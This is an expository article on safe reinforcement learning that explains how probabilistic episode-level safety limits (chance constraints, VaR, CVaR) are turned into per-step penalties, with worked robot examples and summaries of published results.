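# Turning probabilistic safety constraints into per-step penalties in reinforcement learning

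## Why a limit on whole episodes does not fit a learner that adds up steps

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act over a sequence of steps. The agent receives a numerical reward at each step, and training steers it towards behaviour that collects a large total. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm, which engineers often state as probabilities. For example, a delivery robot may hit something in at most 5% of its runs, or a pump may overheat in at most one shift in a thousand. Such a limit applies to a whole episode, meaning one complete run of the agent from start to end, but standard training methods use signals that arrive at every step and add up. Training an agent under a probabilistic limit therefore requires converting the limit into such a signal, usually a penalty per step, and the conversion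 can change which behaviour the limit permits.

### What a standard learner does with a sum

At each time step t, the agent observes a state s_t, a description of its situation, and picks an action a_t. The environment responds with a reward r(s_t, a_t) and a new state. The agent chooses actions using its policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) uses chess to show when this set-up is useful, since the goal is obvious but the agent has to learn how to reach it by playing. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

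An episode has T+1 steps, from t = 0 to t = T. Training maximises the expected discounted return

J(π) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … + γ^T r_T ],

where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

Because the return is a sum, it splits into the present step and everything after it. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s onward. Then

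V(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state. (If episodes have a fixed length, the state has to include the time.) This is the Bellman recursion. It lets a learner correct its estimate for s after a single step, by comparing the estimate with the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for s′. The learner need not wait for the episode to end, and it need not know how the agent came to be in s. A learned estimate of this kind is a critic.

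Many algorithms adjust the policy itself, using the policy gradient. They describe the policy with a vector of numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and move θ in the direction that raises the expected return. The probability of an episode is a product of the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities, and θ affects only the action probabilities. For any number R that one can compute from an episode, it follows that

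∇E[R] = E[ R · Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) ],

with ∇ the gradient with respect to θ. In this general form every action in the episode gets the same weight R, the good ones along with the bad. A sum of rewards allows something better. The action at step t cannot change the rewards that came before it, and the terms that pair it with those rewards average to zero. The learner can drop them and weight each action only by the rewards from that step onward, which reduces the noise in the gradient, and a critic can stand in for the later rewards to reduce it further.

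Costs can go through the same machinery. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c(s, a) ≥ 0 at every step and a limit d on the expected total:

maximise J(π) subject to E[C] ≤ d, where C = c(s_0, a_0) + … + c(s_T, a_T).

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the popularity of this form to its affinity with the ordinary value function. If rewards and costs have the same discount factor, then

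E[ Σ_t γ^t r_t ] − λ E[ Σ_t γ^t c_t ] = E[ Σ_t γ^t (r_t − λ c_t) ]

for any weight λ. The left side is a trade-off between two totals. The right side is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single penalised reward, r − λc. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, reach the same reward from the Lagrangian of the constrained problem, J(π) − λ(E[C] − d), whose remaining term λd is the same for every policy. The weight λ is then a Lagrange multiplier, which most algorithms raise while the average cost is above d and lower while it is below.

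### Two kinds of chance constraint

A chance constraint requires the probability of a bad episode to be at most δ. In some applications a bad episode is one that enters a set of unsafe states, for example positions in which a robot touches an obstacle:

P( s_t is unsafe for some t from 0 to T ) ≤ δ.

This is a joint chance constraint, since one probability covers all the steps together. In other applications no single step is a failure and harm accumulates, as when an electric car uses up its battery before it reaches a charging station. The constraint then applies to the total:

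P( C > d ) ≤ δ.

A joint chance constraint also fits this second formula. If every step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1 and d = 0, then C exceeds d exactly when the episode has entered the unsafe set. Costs here are not discounted. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) also leave costs undiscounted for the chance constraint in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, arguing that in many engineering problems a future threat is often as important as a present one.

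The probability P(C > d) is the expectation of an indicator that equals 1 if the episode's total cost C exceeds d and 0 otherwise. A learner that adds up steps can handle expectations, but this indicator does not split into per-step costs that each depend on only one state and one action. Suppose d = 5 and two episodes reach the same state before their last step, one with an accumulated cost of 3 and the other with 1. If both then take the same action, which adds a cost of 3, their totals are 6 and 4, so only the first episode violates the limit. A critic that receives only the state has to give both the same estimate.

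The occupancy measure gives another way to see the mismatch. It records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted if γ is below 1. Expected cost is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so a small CMDP with known transition probabilities reduces to a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. A chance constraint depends on more than these frequencies. Suppose an episode has two steps, a single state, and a choice at each step between an action that costs 4 and one that costs nothing. One policy tosses a coin at the start and repeats the chosen action, while another tosses a fresh coin at each step. Both take the costly action half the time at each step, so both have an expected total cost of 4. But the total exceeds 5 in half of the episodes under the first policy and in a quarter of them under the second. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning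 Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, identify this dependence on the whole trajectory as one source of the difficulty, along with the generally non-convex set of permitted policies.

A recursion becomes available again once the state includes a record of the past, a device known as state augmentation. Let b be the budget that remains, starting at d and falling by c(s, a) at each step. Lu and Yi keep a table of violation probabilities q(s, b, t), which in undiscounted form obeys

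q(s, b, t) = Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) · q(s′, b − c(s, a), t+1),

where a is the policy's action, and the value after the last step is 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise. In the two episodes that had spent 3 and 1, the remaining budgets are 2 and 4, and the table has a separate entry for each.

To keep the table finite, Lu and Yi round the initial budget down and every charge up. Rounding this way never understates the risk of violation, but it can reject a policy whose true total often falls just short of the limit. With budget units of 1, for instance, nine charges of 0.5 become nine charges of 1, so a true total of 4.5 counts as 9. Their guarantee also assumes a planner that can search the policies on the enlarged state, and they do not claim that this search is fast.

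### Value-at-risk, conditional value-at-risk and four example policies

Four policies for a warehouse robot show how the constraints differ. The cost is the number of seconds the robot spends too close to people in an episode. The limit is d = 5 seconds, and the probability of exceeding it may be at most δ = 0.05.

- Policy A always costs 4.
- Policy B costs 50 with probability 0.04 and 0 otherwise.
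- Policy C costs 6 with probability 0.10 and 0 otherwise. (The letter C on its own always means total cost.)
- Policy D costs 4.5 with probability 0.10 and 2 otherwise.

All four policies satisfy E[C] ≤ 5. Only policy C breaks the chance constraint, because one in ten of its episodes goes over the limit. Yet policy C has the lowest expected cost, at 0.6, followed by B at 2, D at 2.25 and A at 4. A learner that ranked policies only by average cost would prefer C and B, which sometimes exceed the limit, to D and A, which never do.

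Two measures from finance describe the expensive end of the cost distribution. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest cost level that at most a fraction δ of episodes exceed:

VaR_δ(C) = min{ z : P(C > z) ≤ δ }.

Requiring VaR_δ(C) ≤ d is the same as requiring P(C > d) ≤ δ, so Chow and colleagues call a limit on VaR a "chance constraint". Policy B has a value-at-risk of 0 because only 4% of its episodes have a cost above 0, and this value stays the same whether those episodes have a cost of 50 or 5,000.

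Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction δ of episodes. In symbols,

CVaR_δ(C) = (1/δ) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − δ to 1,

where F⁻¹(u) is the cost level at position u when one lines up all episodes from cheapest to dearest. Some authors index both measures by the confidence level, here 0.95, instead of the tail fraction 0.05.

Common definitions of CVaR agree when costs are continuous but can differ when costs take only a few values. The worst 5% of policy B's episodes consist of the 4% that cost 50 and another 1% that cost 0, so its CVaR is (0.04 × 50 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.05 = 40. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, described the measure in 2019 as the average of all losses that exceed VaR, which for policy B would be 50. Chow and colleagues explain it, for continuous costs, as the expected cost given that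 the cost is at least VaR. Because policy B's VaR is 0, applying that definition to it would include every episode and give 2.

| Policy | Expected cost | P(C > 5) | VaR | CVaR | Meets chance constraint | Meets CVaR ≤ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | yes | yes |
| B | 2 | 0.04 | 0 | 40 | yes | no |
| C | 0.6 | 0.10 | 6 | 6 | no | no |
| D | 2.25 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | yes | yes |

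Policy B shows that many harmless episodes can offset a rare catastrophe in an average. *SteinGate* (2026), a paper on tail-sensitive training, gives this weakness as its reason for going beyond expected cost. Adjusting λ does not help, because the mean is the only feature of the cost distribution that affects the adjustment. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but the CVaR of its worst tenth is 100.

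They also measured how far trained agents show this pattern. They took five standard algorithms that limit expected cost, trained them on three simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25, and ran each final policy for 100 episodes. The average cost of the worst ten episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. However, the mean cost was also over budget in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task. This limits what the results show about the choice of constraint, because failing to meet a constraint is a separate problem from choosing the wrong one. The exception was an algorithm called constrained policy optimization, which on one task had a mean cost of 19 and a worst-tenth average of 139, over three training runs. Its return was only 2.9, while three of the other algorithms reached about 25. The gap between mean and tail therefore does occur in practice, but this experiment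 gives only one instance where the mean constraint was satisfied.

### Where these constraints come from

Chance constraints began in operations research with *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958), which dealt with the scheduling of heating oil. *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) later explained that Standard Oil of New Jersey had a policy of meeting all demand, but some weather would produce more demand than it could supply. A first model treated the weather as an opponent in a game, but "clairvoyant malevolence" seemed a poor description of weather. The team wanted a rule that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time", so they limited the probability of breaking it. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) presented the idea as a general tool for planning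 under uncertainty.

CVaR came from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000) showed how to choose a portfolio that keeps it low. A 2002 sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covered losses that take discrete values, as policy B's costs do. In January 2016, the Basel Committee moved its market-risk rules for banks from value-at-risk to expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, to capture tail risk. In reinforcement learning, Kushwaha and colleagues credit Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) with constraints on the probability of failure, and Chow and colleagues date CVaR in Markov decision processes to work from 2006 onward. That earlier work mostly sought exact solutions, which limited it to small problems. Chow and colleagues developed learning algorithms for both a chance constraint and a CVaR constraint on an episode's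 cost.

### Three relations between a requirement and its replacement

A surrogate is the constraint or cost that a learner optimises in place of the original requirement. Wachi and colleagues define two relations between a surrogate and the original by comparing the sets of policies that satisfy each. If the sets are identical, the original is *transformable* into the surrogate, and the conversion is exact. If every policy that satisfies the surrogate also satisfies the original, though perhaps not the reverse, the surrogate is a *conservative approximation*, which many authors call a safe approximation. The survey has no name for a surrogate that allows some policies that violate the original. Its seven formulations include the joint chance constraint, but not CVaR or P(C > d) ≤ δ with δ above zero. The definitions apply unchanged to both, since they only compare sets of policies.

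Wachi and colleagues exactly convert the strictest total-cost requirement, that C stay within d with probability one, into a requirement that each step's cost not exceed the remaining budget. With d = 5 and three costs of 2, the remaining budgets before each step are 5, 3 and 1. The third cost exceeds the remaining budget of 1, and the total of 6 exceeds d. The two requirements are equivalent because costs are never negative, so once the total exceeds d, later steps cannot bring it back down.

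CVaR ≤ d is a safe approximation of the chance constraint. CVaR averages cost levels that are all at least as high as VaR, so it is never lower than VaR, and a policy with CVaR ≤ 5 must also have P(C > 5) ≤ 0.05. Rockafellar and Uryasev note the same implication for portfolios. In the example, A and D pass both tests, while B meets the chance constraint but fails the CVaR test. Whether rejecting B is a loss depends on the purpose of the 5% rule. If 50 seconds near people is far worse than 6, the CVaR test covers a danger that the original rule does not. If every breach is equally bad, as when a parcel either arrives intact or does not, B meets the specification and the CVaR test rejects it with no safety benefit.

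Expected cost ≤ 5 is neither an exact nor a safe substitute for the chance constraint P(C > 5) ≤ 0.05. It admits policy C, which breaks the chance constraint, and rejects a policy that costs 200 with probability 0.04 and nothing otherwise, which meets the chance constraint but has an expected cost of 8. A tighter limit on expected cost can make the substitute safe. For example, a limit of zero forces practically every episode to cost nothing, which satisfies the chance constraint, but it also rules out all four policies, including A and D, whose episodes never cost more than 5.

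## Charging every unsafe step

If every unsafe step has a cost of 1, limiting the expected total cost to δ is enough to guarantee the joint chance constraint. The limit need not be zero.

### From a probability to an expected count

Let u_t be 1 if the state s_t is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and let N = u_0 + … + u_T be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. An episode that stays safe has N = 0, and any other episode has N of at least 1. The indicator of a failed episode is therefore never larger than N, and taking expectations gives

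P( N ≥ 1 ) ≤ E[N] = P(s_0 is unsafe) + … + P(s_T is unsafe).

This is Boole's inequality, or the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. A policy with E[N] ≤ δ therefore fails in at most a fraction δ of its episodes. The limit on E[N] is thus a safe approximation of the joint chance constraint. Because u_t depends only on the current state, a standard learner can handle it through the penalised reward r − λu_t.

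Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2015) applied this conversion to dynamic programming in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step to find the best action in every state when the transition probabilities are known. They observed that constrained versions of the method could handle only limits on a sum of one-step costs, and a joint chance constraint does not have this form. Wachi and colleagues credit them with replacing the constraint with a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps.

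*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) did the same for agents that have to learn from experience. Its constraint is that, on average, at least 1 − δ/(T+1) of an episode's steps must be safe. The permitted unsafe share is therefore δ/(T+1), which is 0.0005 for an episode of 100 steps and δ = 0.05. Multiplying this share by the T+1 steps gives E[N] ≤ δ again.

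The division by T+1 is essential. Suppose a designer skipped the division and allowed an unsafe share of 0.05. An agent with an independent 5% chance of being unsafe at each of 100 steps would meet that limit, yet 99.4% of its episodes would contain a violation. Paternain and colleagues point out that meeting the looser limit is necessary for the chance constraint but not sufficient.

A strict limit may rule out every policy. Paternain and colleagues show that a suitable policy exists if some policy fails with probability at most δ/(T+1). Even if every step of its failed episodes were unsafe, those episodes would add at most δ to E[N]. With 100 steps and δ = 0.05, such a policy fails in at most one episode out of 2,000. This condition isn't necessary, since a policy that fails in 5% of episodes also qualifies if each failure lasts a single step. Their learning algorithm also requires that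 some policy satisfy the limit with some margin.

In a test of the method, a simulated agent had to reach a goal in a square field while avoiding each of five obstacles with probability 0.999. Each obstacle had its own multiplier. After about 10,000 of the 40,000 training iterations, average safety had reached the required level for all five. The final multipliers ranged from 1.128, for an obstacle that was easy to go round, to 2.835, for one near the goal that forced a long detour. With all five multipliers fixed at the lowest value, the agent missed the required safety level. With all five fixed at the highest value, it met the level but collected less reward.

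The final policy was safer than required. Paternain and colleagues attribute this to their algorithm, which updates the policy and the multipliers in parallel and may settle inside the limit. The gap between E[N] and the failure probability could have the same effect. Each evaluation used 500 runs, which is few for a limit of one failure in a thousand. Even 500 runs without a failure would be compatible with a true risk of up to about 0.6% at 95% confidence.

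Control engineers use Boole's inequality slightly differently. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) divides a joint constraint into individual ones, each with its own permitted risk, and requires these risks to add up to no more than δ. The planner then has to decide how to divide the risk. An equal division over 100 steps would forbid a robot from passing through a doorway that carries a risk of 0.04, even if the rest of its journey were almost free of risk. According to *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), a survey of chance-constrained optimisation, choosing the division and the plan together makes the problem intractable. The limit on E[N] applies only to the sum, so the planner doesn't have to choose a division. The robot can take a risk of 0.04 at the doorway and 0.01 elsewhere without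 anyone fixing those numbers in advance.

### How much the count overstates the risk

The expected count is the product of two quantities:

E[N] = P( N ≥ 1 ) × (average number of unsafe steps in a failed episode).

So the expected count overstates the risk by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in a failed episode. Consider a policy that enters the unsafe region in 2% of episodes and stays there for ten steps each time. Its risk is 0.02, within a limit of δ = 0.05. But its expected count is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, four times the limit, so the policy violates the surrogate constraint. With visits of this length, a policy satisfies the constraint only if it enters the unsafe region in at most 0.5% of episodes.

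*Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020) describes the same problem in electricity networks, where splitting a joint constraint by Boole's inequality typically gives overly conservative results, particularly if some of the individual constraints are perfectly correlated. Consecutive steps of an episode are often strongly correlated, because a robot that is inside a forbidden zone at one step will probably still be there at the next. Shorter time steps make the problem worse. If the step is halved, a visit to the zone that lasted ten steps lasts twenty, so the number of unsafe steps doubles although the robot's path has not changed.

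Without this correlation, the loss can be small. The 2019 survey cites a result that Boole's inequality can be conservative even when the constraints are independent and the risk is divided among them in the best possible way. For rare events, however, the difference is slight. With 100 independent steps that each have a risk of 0.0005, the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05 and the probability of at least one is 0.0488. The inequality is exact when no episode can contain more than one unsafe step, for example because the episode ends at its first violation.

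The power-flow paper keeps a simpler constraint and adjusts its safety margin by bisection until the joint violation probability reaches the desired value. A reinforcement learning engineer could similarly raise the limit on E[N] above δ and measure how many episodes fail. In the ten-step example, a limit of 0.5 would correspond to a risk of 0.05, but only while failed episodes average ten unsafe steps. The same limit would also allow a policy that fails in half of all episodes for one step each, so the engineer would have to rely on tests of the final policy, rather than on the inequality, for assurance that the risk is acceptable.

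A numerical example in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) shows two effects of overstating the risk. Evaluating a fixed policy by its count underestimates the policy's safety. Optimising against the count also produces a different policy, with a worse trade-off between task performance and true safety. However, the planner that used the exact probability kept travelling through the restricted area once it had entered, because the episode was already unsafe and only task performance still mattered. A penalty for every unsafe step gives the agent an incentive to leave, which is useful when a robot disturbs people for as long as it stays near them. If the harm is complete at the first contact, as when a vase breaks, the later penalties restrict the policy without preventing any harm.

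### What the stricter limit costs in reward

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, bound the reward that an agent can lose through this conversion. Let J_chance be the highest expected return of any policy that satisfies the joint chance constraint, and J_count the highest return of any policy with E[N] ≤ δ. Returns and costs are undiscounted. Their theorem states that

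J_count ≤ J_chance ≤ J_count + λ* δT/(T+1).

Here λ* is the optimal Lagrange multiplier of the surrogate when its constraint limits the expected share of unsafe steps, E[N]/(T+1) ≤ δ/(T+1). It is the rate at which the best achievable return rises as that limit loosens.

The proof places the chance constraint between two limits on the share of unsafe steps. By Boole's inequality, every policy that meets the stricter limit, δ/(T+1), also satisfies the chance constraint. Every policy that satisfies the chance constraint also meets the looser limit, δ, because a failed episode has at most T+1 unsafe steps and so E[N] ≤ (T+1) × P(N ≥ 1) ≤ (T+1)δ. Allowing more policies cannot lower the best return, so J_chance lies between J_count, the best return under the stricter limit, and the best return under the looser one.

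Going from the strict limit to the loose one raises the permitted share by δ − δ/(T+1) = δT/(T+1). If the best return is a concave function of the permitted share, meaning that each further loosening brings no more reward than the one before, its curve lies below its tangent at the strict limit. That tangent has slope λ*, so the two returns differ by at most λ* times δT/(T+1).

The curve is concave because Chen and colleagues assume that the learner's policy class can represent any policy. For any two policies, there is then a third that takes each action in each state as often as the first two do on average, so its return and its share of unsafe steps are the averages of theirs. If the class is too small to contain this third policy, the curve can have jumps, and loosening the limit slightly may bring a large gain that λ* does not predict. Chen and colleagues add that the theorem also holds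 for classes that can approximate any policy, such as large neural networks, with an extra error that shrinks as the class grows. The theorem compares the best policies under each constraint, and a training run may not find either of them.

It is tempting to conclude from the factor δ that the loss must be small under a strict safety requirement. But λ* also depends on δ, as Chen and colleagues caution, and it can grow faster than δ shrinks. Suppose a delivery robot has episodes of 100 steps and chooses one of three routes at the start, possibly at random:

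- A long detour is never unsafe and has a return of 0.
- A main road has a return of 10 and is unsafe in 0.1% of episodes, for ten steps each time.
- A shortcut has a return of 12 and is unsafe in 10% of episodes, also for ten steps each time.

The expected number of unsafe steps is 0 on the detour, 0.01 on the main road and 1 on the shortcut. With δ = 0.05, the surrogate lets the robot use the main road most of the time and the shortcut in about 4% of episodes. The chance constraint would allow the shortcut in about 49% of episodes, which gives a slightly higher return. With δ = 0.001, the chance constraint allows the main road every time. The surrogate requires an expected count of at most 0.001, so the robot must take the detour in nine episodes out of ten.

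| δ | Best return under the chance constraint | Best return under the count limit | Actual loss | λ* | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.99 | 10.08 | 0.91 | 202 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 100,000 | 99 |

Making the requirement fifty times stricter increases the actual loss about tenfold. At the lower limit, the robot is choosing between the main road and the detour, and a little more permitted risk is worth far more there than in the choice between the main road and the shortcut. The loss eventually falls to 0.9 at δ = 0.0001 and to zero at δ = 0, where the two constraints permit the same policies.

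The outcome is worse if every available policy carries some risk. Without the detour, every policy would have an expected count of at least 0.01, so the surrogate would have no solution at δ = 0.001, even though the main road satisfies the chance constraint.

The table also shows that the bound can be far above the actual loss. The bound's proof allows for failed episodes that are unsafe at every step, whereas those in the example are unsafe at ten of the 100 steps. The bound is exact in the extreme case. If the robot's only alternative to the detour were a route with a return of 10 that was unsafe at all 100 steps, the chance constraint would permit it in 5% of episodes and the surrogate in 0.05%. The loss would be 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.495, which equals the bound with λ* = 10.

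The bound also depends on the length of the episode, even though T/(T+1) is close to 1 for any long episode. If μ is the penalty for one unsafe step, then λ* = (T+1)μ, and the bound becomes μδT. So if μ stays fixed, an episode ten times as long has a bound about ten times as large.

Chen and colleagues compared the two constraints on simulated navigation tasks. They trained agents with fixed penalties of various sizes, some based on the count and others on the probability that the whole episode stays safe, and evaluated each agent on 500 episodes. For the same fraction of safe episodes, agents with the probability-based penalty generally had higher returns. The theoretical bound was above those returns, sometimes by a wide margin. The bound shrank as the safety level rose in a 20-step task, but did not clearly decrease in a 100-step task with a simpler type of policy. Chen and colleagues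 attribute the difference to a larger λ* in the second task, where the simpler policies made the constraint harder to satisfy. Restricting the policies in this way also departs from the theorem's assumption, so the second task is more useful for illustrating the role of λ* than for testing the bound.

### What discounting breaks

The derivation gives every unsafe step a weight of 1, but many learning algorithms discount costs along with rewards, so later unsafe steps count for less. The expected discounted count can therefore be smaller than the probability of failure, and limiting it to δ no longer guarantees that the chance constraint holds over the whole episode.

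Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far the guarantee weakens. They subtract an allowance of δ/(T+1) from the charge at each step and require the discounted sum of the results to be at most zero:

E[ Σ_t γ^t (u_t − δ/(T+1)) ] ≤ 0.

Without discounting, this is the limit E[N] ≤ δ. With discounting, the constraint only ensures that the probability of a violation is at most δκ, where

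κ = (1 − γ^(T+1)) / ( (T+1)(1 − γ)γ^T ).

For T = 99 and γ = 0.99, κ is about 1.71, so a nominal limit of 0.05 guarantees a limit of only 0.086. A policy can reach 0.086 by being unsafe only at the last step. The discounted allowances add up to 0.0317 over the episode, and a violation at the last step is weighted by γ^99, or 0.37, so the constraint permits such a violation in 8.6% of episodes.

To restore the guarantee, Mestres and colleagues divide the allowance by κ, which gives

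δγ^T(1 − γ) / (1 − γ^(T+1))

in place of δ/(T+1). In the example the allowance falls from 0.0005 to about 0.00029 per step. Summed over the episode with discounting, the new allowances come to exactly δγ^T, or 0.0185. The guarantee then follows because no step has a weight below γ^T: if the weighted count is at most δγ^T, the unweighted count is at most δ.

Paternain and colleagues had used the same limit for tasks without a fixed end. If the discounted count of unsafe steps over an unlimited future is at most δγ^T, the agent stays safe up to time T with probability at least 1 − δ. The designer can choose any T for which a sufficiently safe policy exists, but the guarantee does not extend beyond T.

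This correction makes the constraint stricter than necessary for early violations. If a policy is only ever unsafe at the first step, it can now be unsafe in at most 1.85% of episodes, although the chance constraint would allow 5%. Longer episodes make the problem much worse. With 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the uncorrected constraint guarantees nothing, because δκ is far above 1, and the corrected limit on the discounted count is about 0.000002. Leaving the costs undiscounted avoids the problem, and choosing a γ closer to 1 reduces it.

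Mestres and colleagues nevertheless kept γ below 1 in their robot experiments because it worked better in combination with a smoother penalty. Their basic penalty gives every safe state the same credit of δ/(T+1). The smoother version gives nearly the full credit deep inside the safe region and reduces it to zero towards the boundary, which encourages the robot to keep its distance. The guarantee still holds because the smoother penalty is never smaller than the basic one. It is also stricter, because a policy that stayed just inside the boundary throughout would earn almost no credit to offset even a single violation. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees were loose compared with the safety they observed.

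### The count limits that benchmarks use

Wachi and colleagues list a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps as a separate safety constraint, with a threshold that the designer can set freely. This limit is a safe approximation of the joint chance constraint only if the threshold is δ or less, and researchers often choose a much higher one.

Safety Gymnasium is a widely used collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. Its environments return a cost at each step, and the example in its *Basic Usage* guide runs for 1,000 steps and tracks the episode's cost. The training software sets the cost limit. All the results on the *off policy* benchmark page of OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, use a limit of 25. The experiments by Tetteh and Fleming described earlier use the same limit, as do the Safety Gymnasium results listed for Belouadah, Kubler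 and Le Traon (2026).

If each unsafe step counts as 1, a limit of 25 is 500 times the limit of 0.05 that Boole's inequality gives for a 5% risk. An agent can spend 25 steps in a hazard in every episode and still meet the limit of 25. Chen and colleagues object to such constraints for this reason, citing autonomous driving, where even one collision is unacceptable.

A limit of 25 does restrict how often episodes can have many unsafe steps. By Markov's inequality, which generalises the argument at the start of this section, the probability that N is at least n is at most E[N]/n. With E[N] ≤ 25, at most 5% of episodes can have 500 or more unsafe steps. For at least one unsafe step, the bound is 25, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

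A benchmark with a limit of 25 can still show how well an algorithm keeps an average cost near a target, and it is much easier to run than one with a limit of 0.05. A policy whose failures last ten steps and occur in 0.5% of episodes has an average cost of exactly 0.05. In about 61% of batches of 100 episodes, no failure would occur and the measured average would be 0. In the rest, the average would be at least 0.1, which is twice the limit. An algorithm that adjusted λ after each batch would keep lowering and raising the penalty even though the policy was exactly on target.

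## Charging an episode once, at its first violation

The expected number of unsafe steps overstates the risk because one failed episode can contain many of them. Penalizing only the first unsafe step, by 1, gives every failed episode a total penalty of 1, so the expected total penalty equals the probability of failure.

### From a bound to an equality

Let f_t be 1 if the state s_t is unsafe and every earlier state was safe, and 0 otherwise. An episode has at most one first unsafe step, so f_0 + … + f_T is 1 in a failed episode and 0 in a safe one. Taking expectations gives

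P( s_t is unsafe for some t from 0 to T ) = E[ f_0 + … + f_T ].

Limiting the right side to δ is therefore exactly equivalent to the joint chance constraint. In the earlier example of three delivery routes, the main road has an expected count of 0.01 but an expected single charge of 0.001. With δ = 0.001, the robot may take the main road in every episode instead of only one in ten.

The charge f_t depends on the past, but one extra bit of memory in the state removes this dependence. Let m_t be a flag that equals 1 up to and including the first violation and 0 afterwards. If u_t is again the indicator of an unsafe state, then f_t = u_t m_t, which depends only on the current state and the flag. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses this flag for tasks without a fixed end. The flag at most doubles the number of states, so a small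 problem with known transition probabilities remains a linear program of manageable size.

A designer can avoid the flag by making failed states absorbing, so the agent can't leave them and receives no further rewards or penalties. In practice, this means ending the episode at the first violation.

### The weighted criterion of Geibel and Wysotzki

The absorbing version goes back to *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005), which defines the risk ρ(s) as the probability of ending in an error state when the agent starts from s. From an error state, the agent moves to an extra end state, and this move has a cost of 1. Placing the cost on this move, rather than on the move into the error state, gives the error state itself a risk of 1, as the definition requires. The risk then obeys the same recursion as an undiscounted value function,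 so a learner can estimate it from single transitions.

Geibel and Wysotzki considered the more obvious solution of a large negative reward for failure. Their objection was that the designer would not know how much risk the resulting policy takes. They also thought it inappropriate to put an explosion in a chemical plant on the same scale as the plant's yield when human lives are at stake. Their algorithm instead estimates the value V and the risk ρ separately and chooses actions that maximise

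ξV(s) − ρ(s).

The weight ξ multiplies the reward, so 1/ξ acts as the penalty λ. Training starts at ξ = 0, which produces a policy with approximately the lowest possible risk and so shows whether any policy can meet the designer's chosen limit δ. To find the penalty, the algorithm then raises ξ in small steps until the risk from some starting state exceeds δ.

They tried this on a six-by-six grid with error states along two edges and two goals, each worth a reward of 1. Each move went in the wrong direction with probability 0.21, and the risk from every starting square had to stay below 0.13. The policy with the lowest risk had an average value of 0.442. A policy trained on reward alone reached 0.46 but exceeded the risk limit from two squares. The search stopped at ξ = 0.64, which corresponds to a penalty of about 1.56 per failure. The resulting policy fell between the other two and met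 the limit from every square. Because the average values of those two policies differed by only about 0.02, the test mainly confirms that the search for ξ works.

The algorithm considers only deterministic policies, which can lower the return. With δ = 0.05, the best policy in the route example takes the shortcut in about half of episodes and the main road in the rest, for a return of 10.99. With a penalty between about 20 and 10,000, the main road has the highest weighted value. With a penalty below that range, the shortcut has the highest weighted value, but it fails in 10% of episodes. No penalty makes a deterministic learner mix the two routes, so the search ends with the main road and a return of 10.

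### What ending the episode changes

Ending an episode at failure also changes the reward. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that their grid had no explicit punishment for errors, but an agent that made one lost its chance of reaching a goal. The size of this implicit penalty depends on the task. Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 1 at each of 100 steps. A fast policy earns this reward at every step but fails after 20 steps in 5% of its episodes, while a careful policy never fails and earns 98 in total. If episodes continue after a failure, the fast policy has a return of 100 and meets a limit of δ = 0.05. If failure ends the episode, its expected return falls to 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 96, and the learner chooses the careful policy. Each failure then reduces the agent's return by 80, in addition to any penalty λ.

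Negative rewards have the opposite effect. If a robot receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches its goal, failing early spares it the remaining negative rewards, so λ has to be large enough to outweigh the incentive to fail early.

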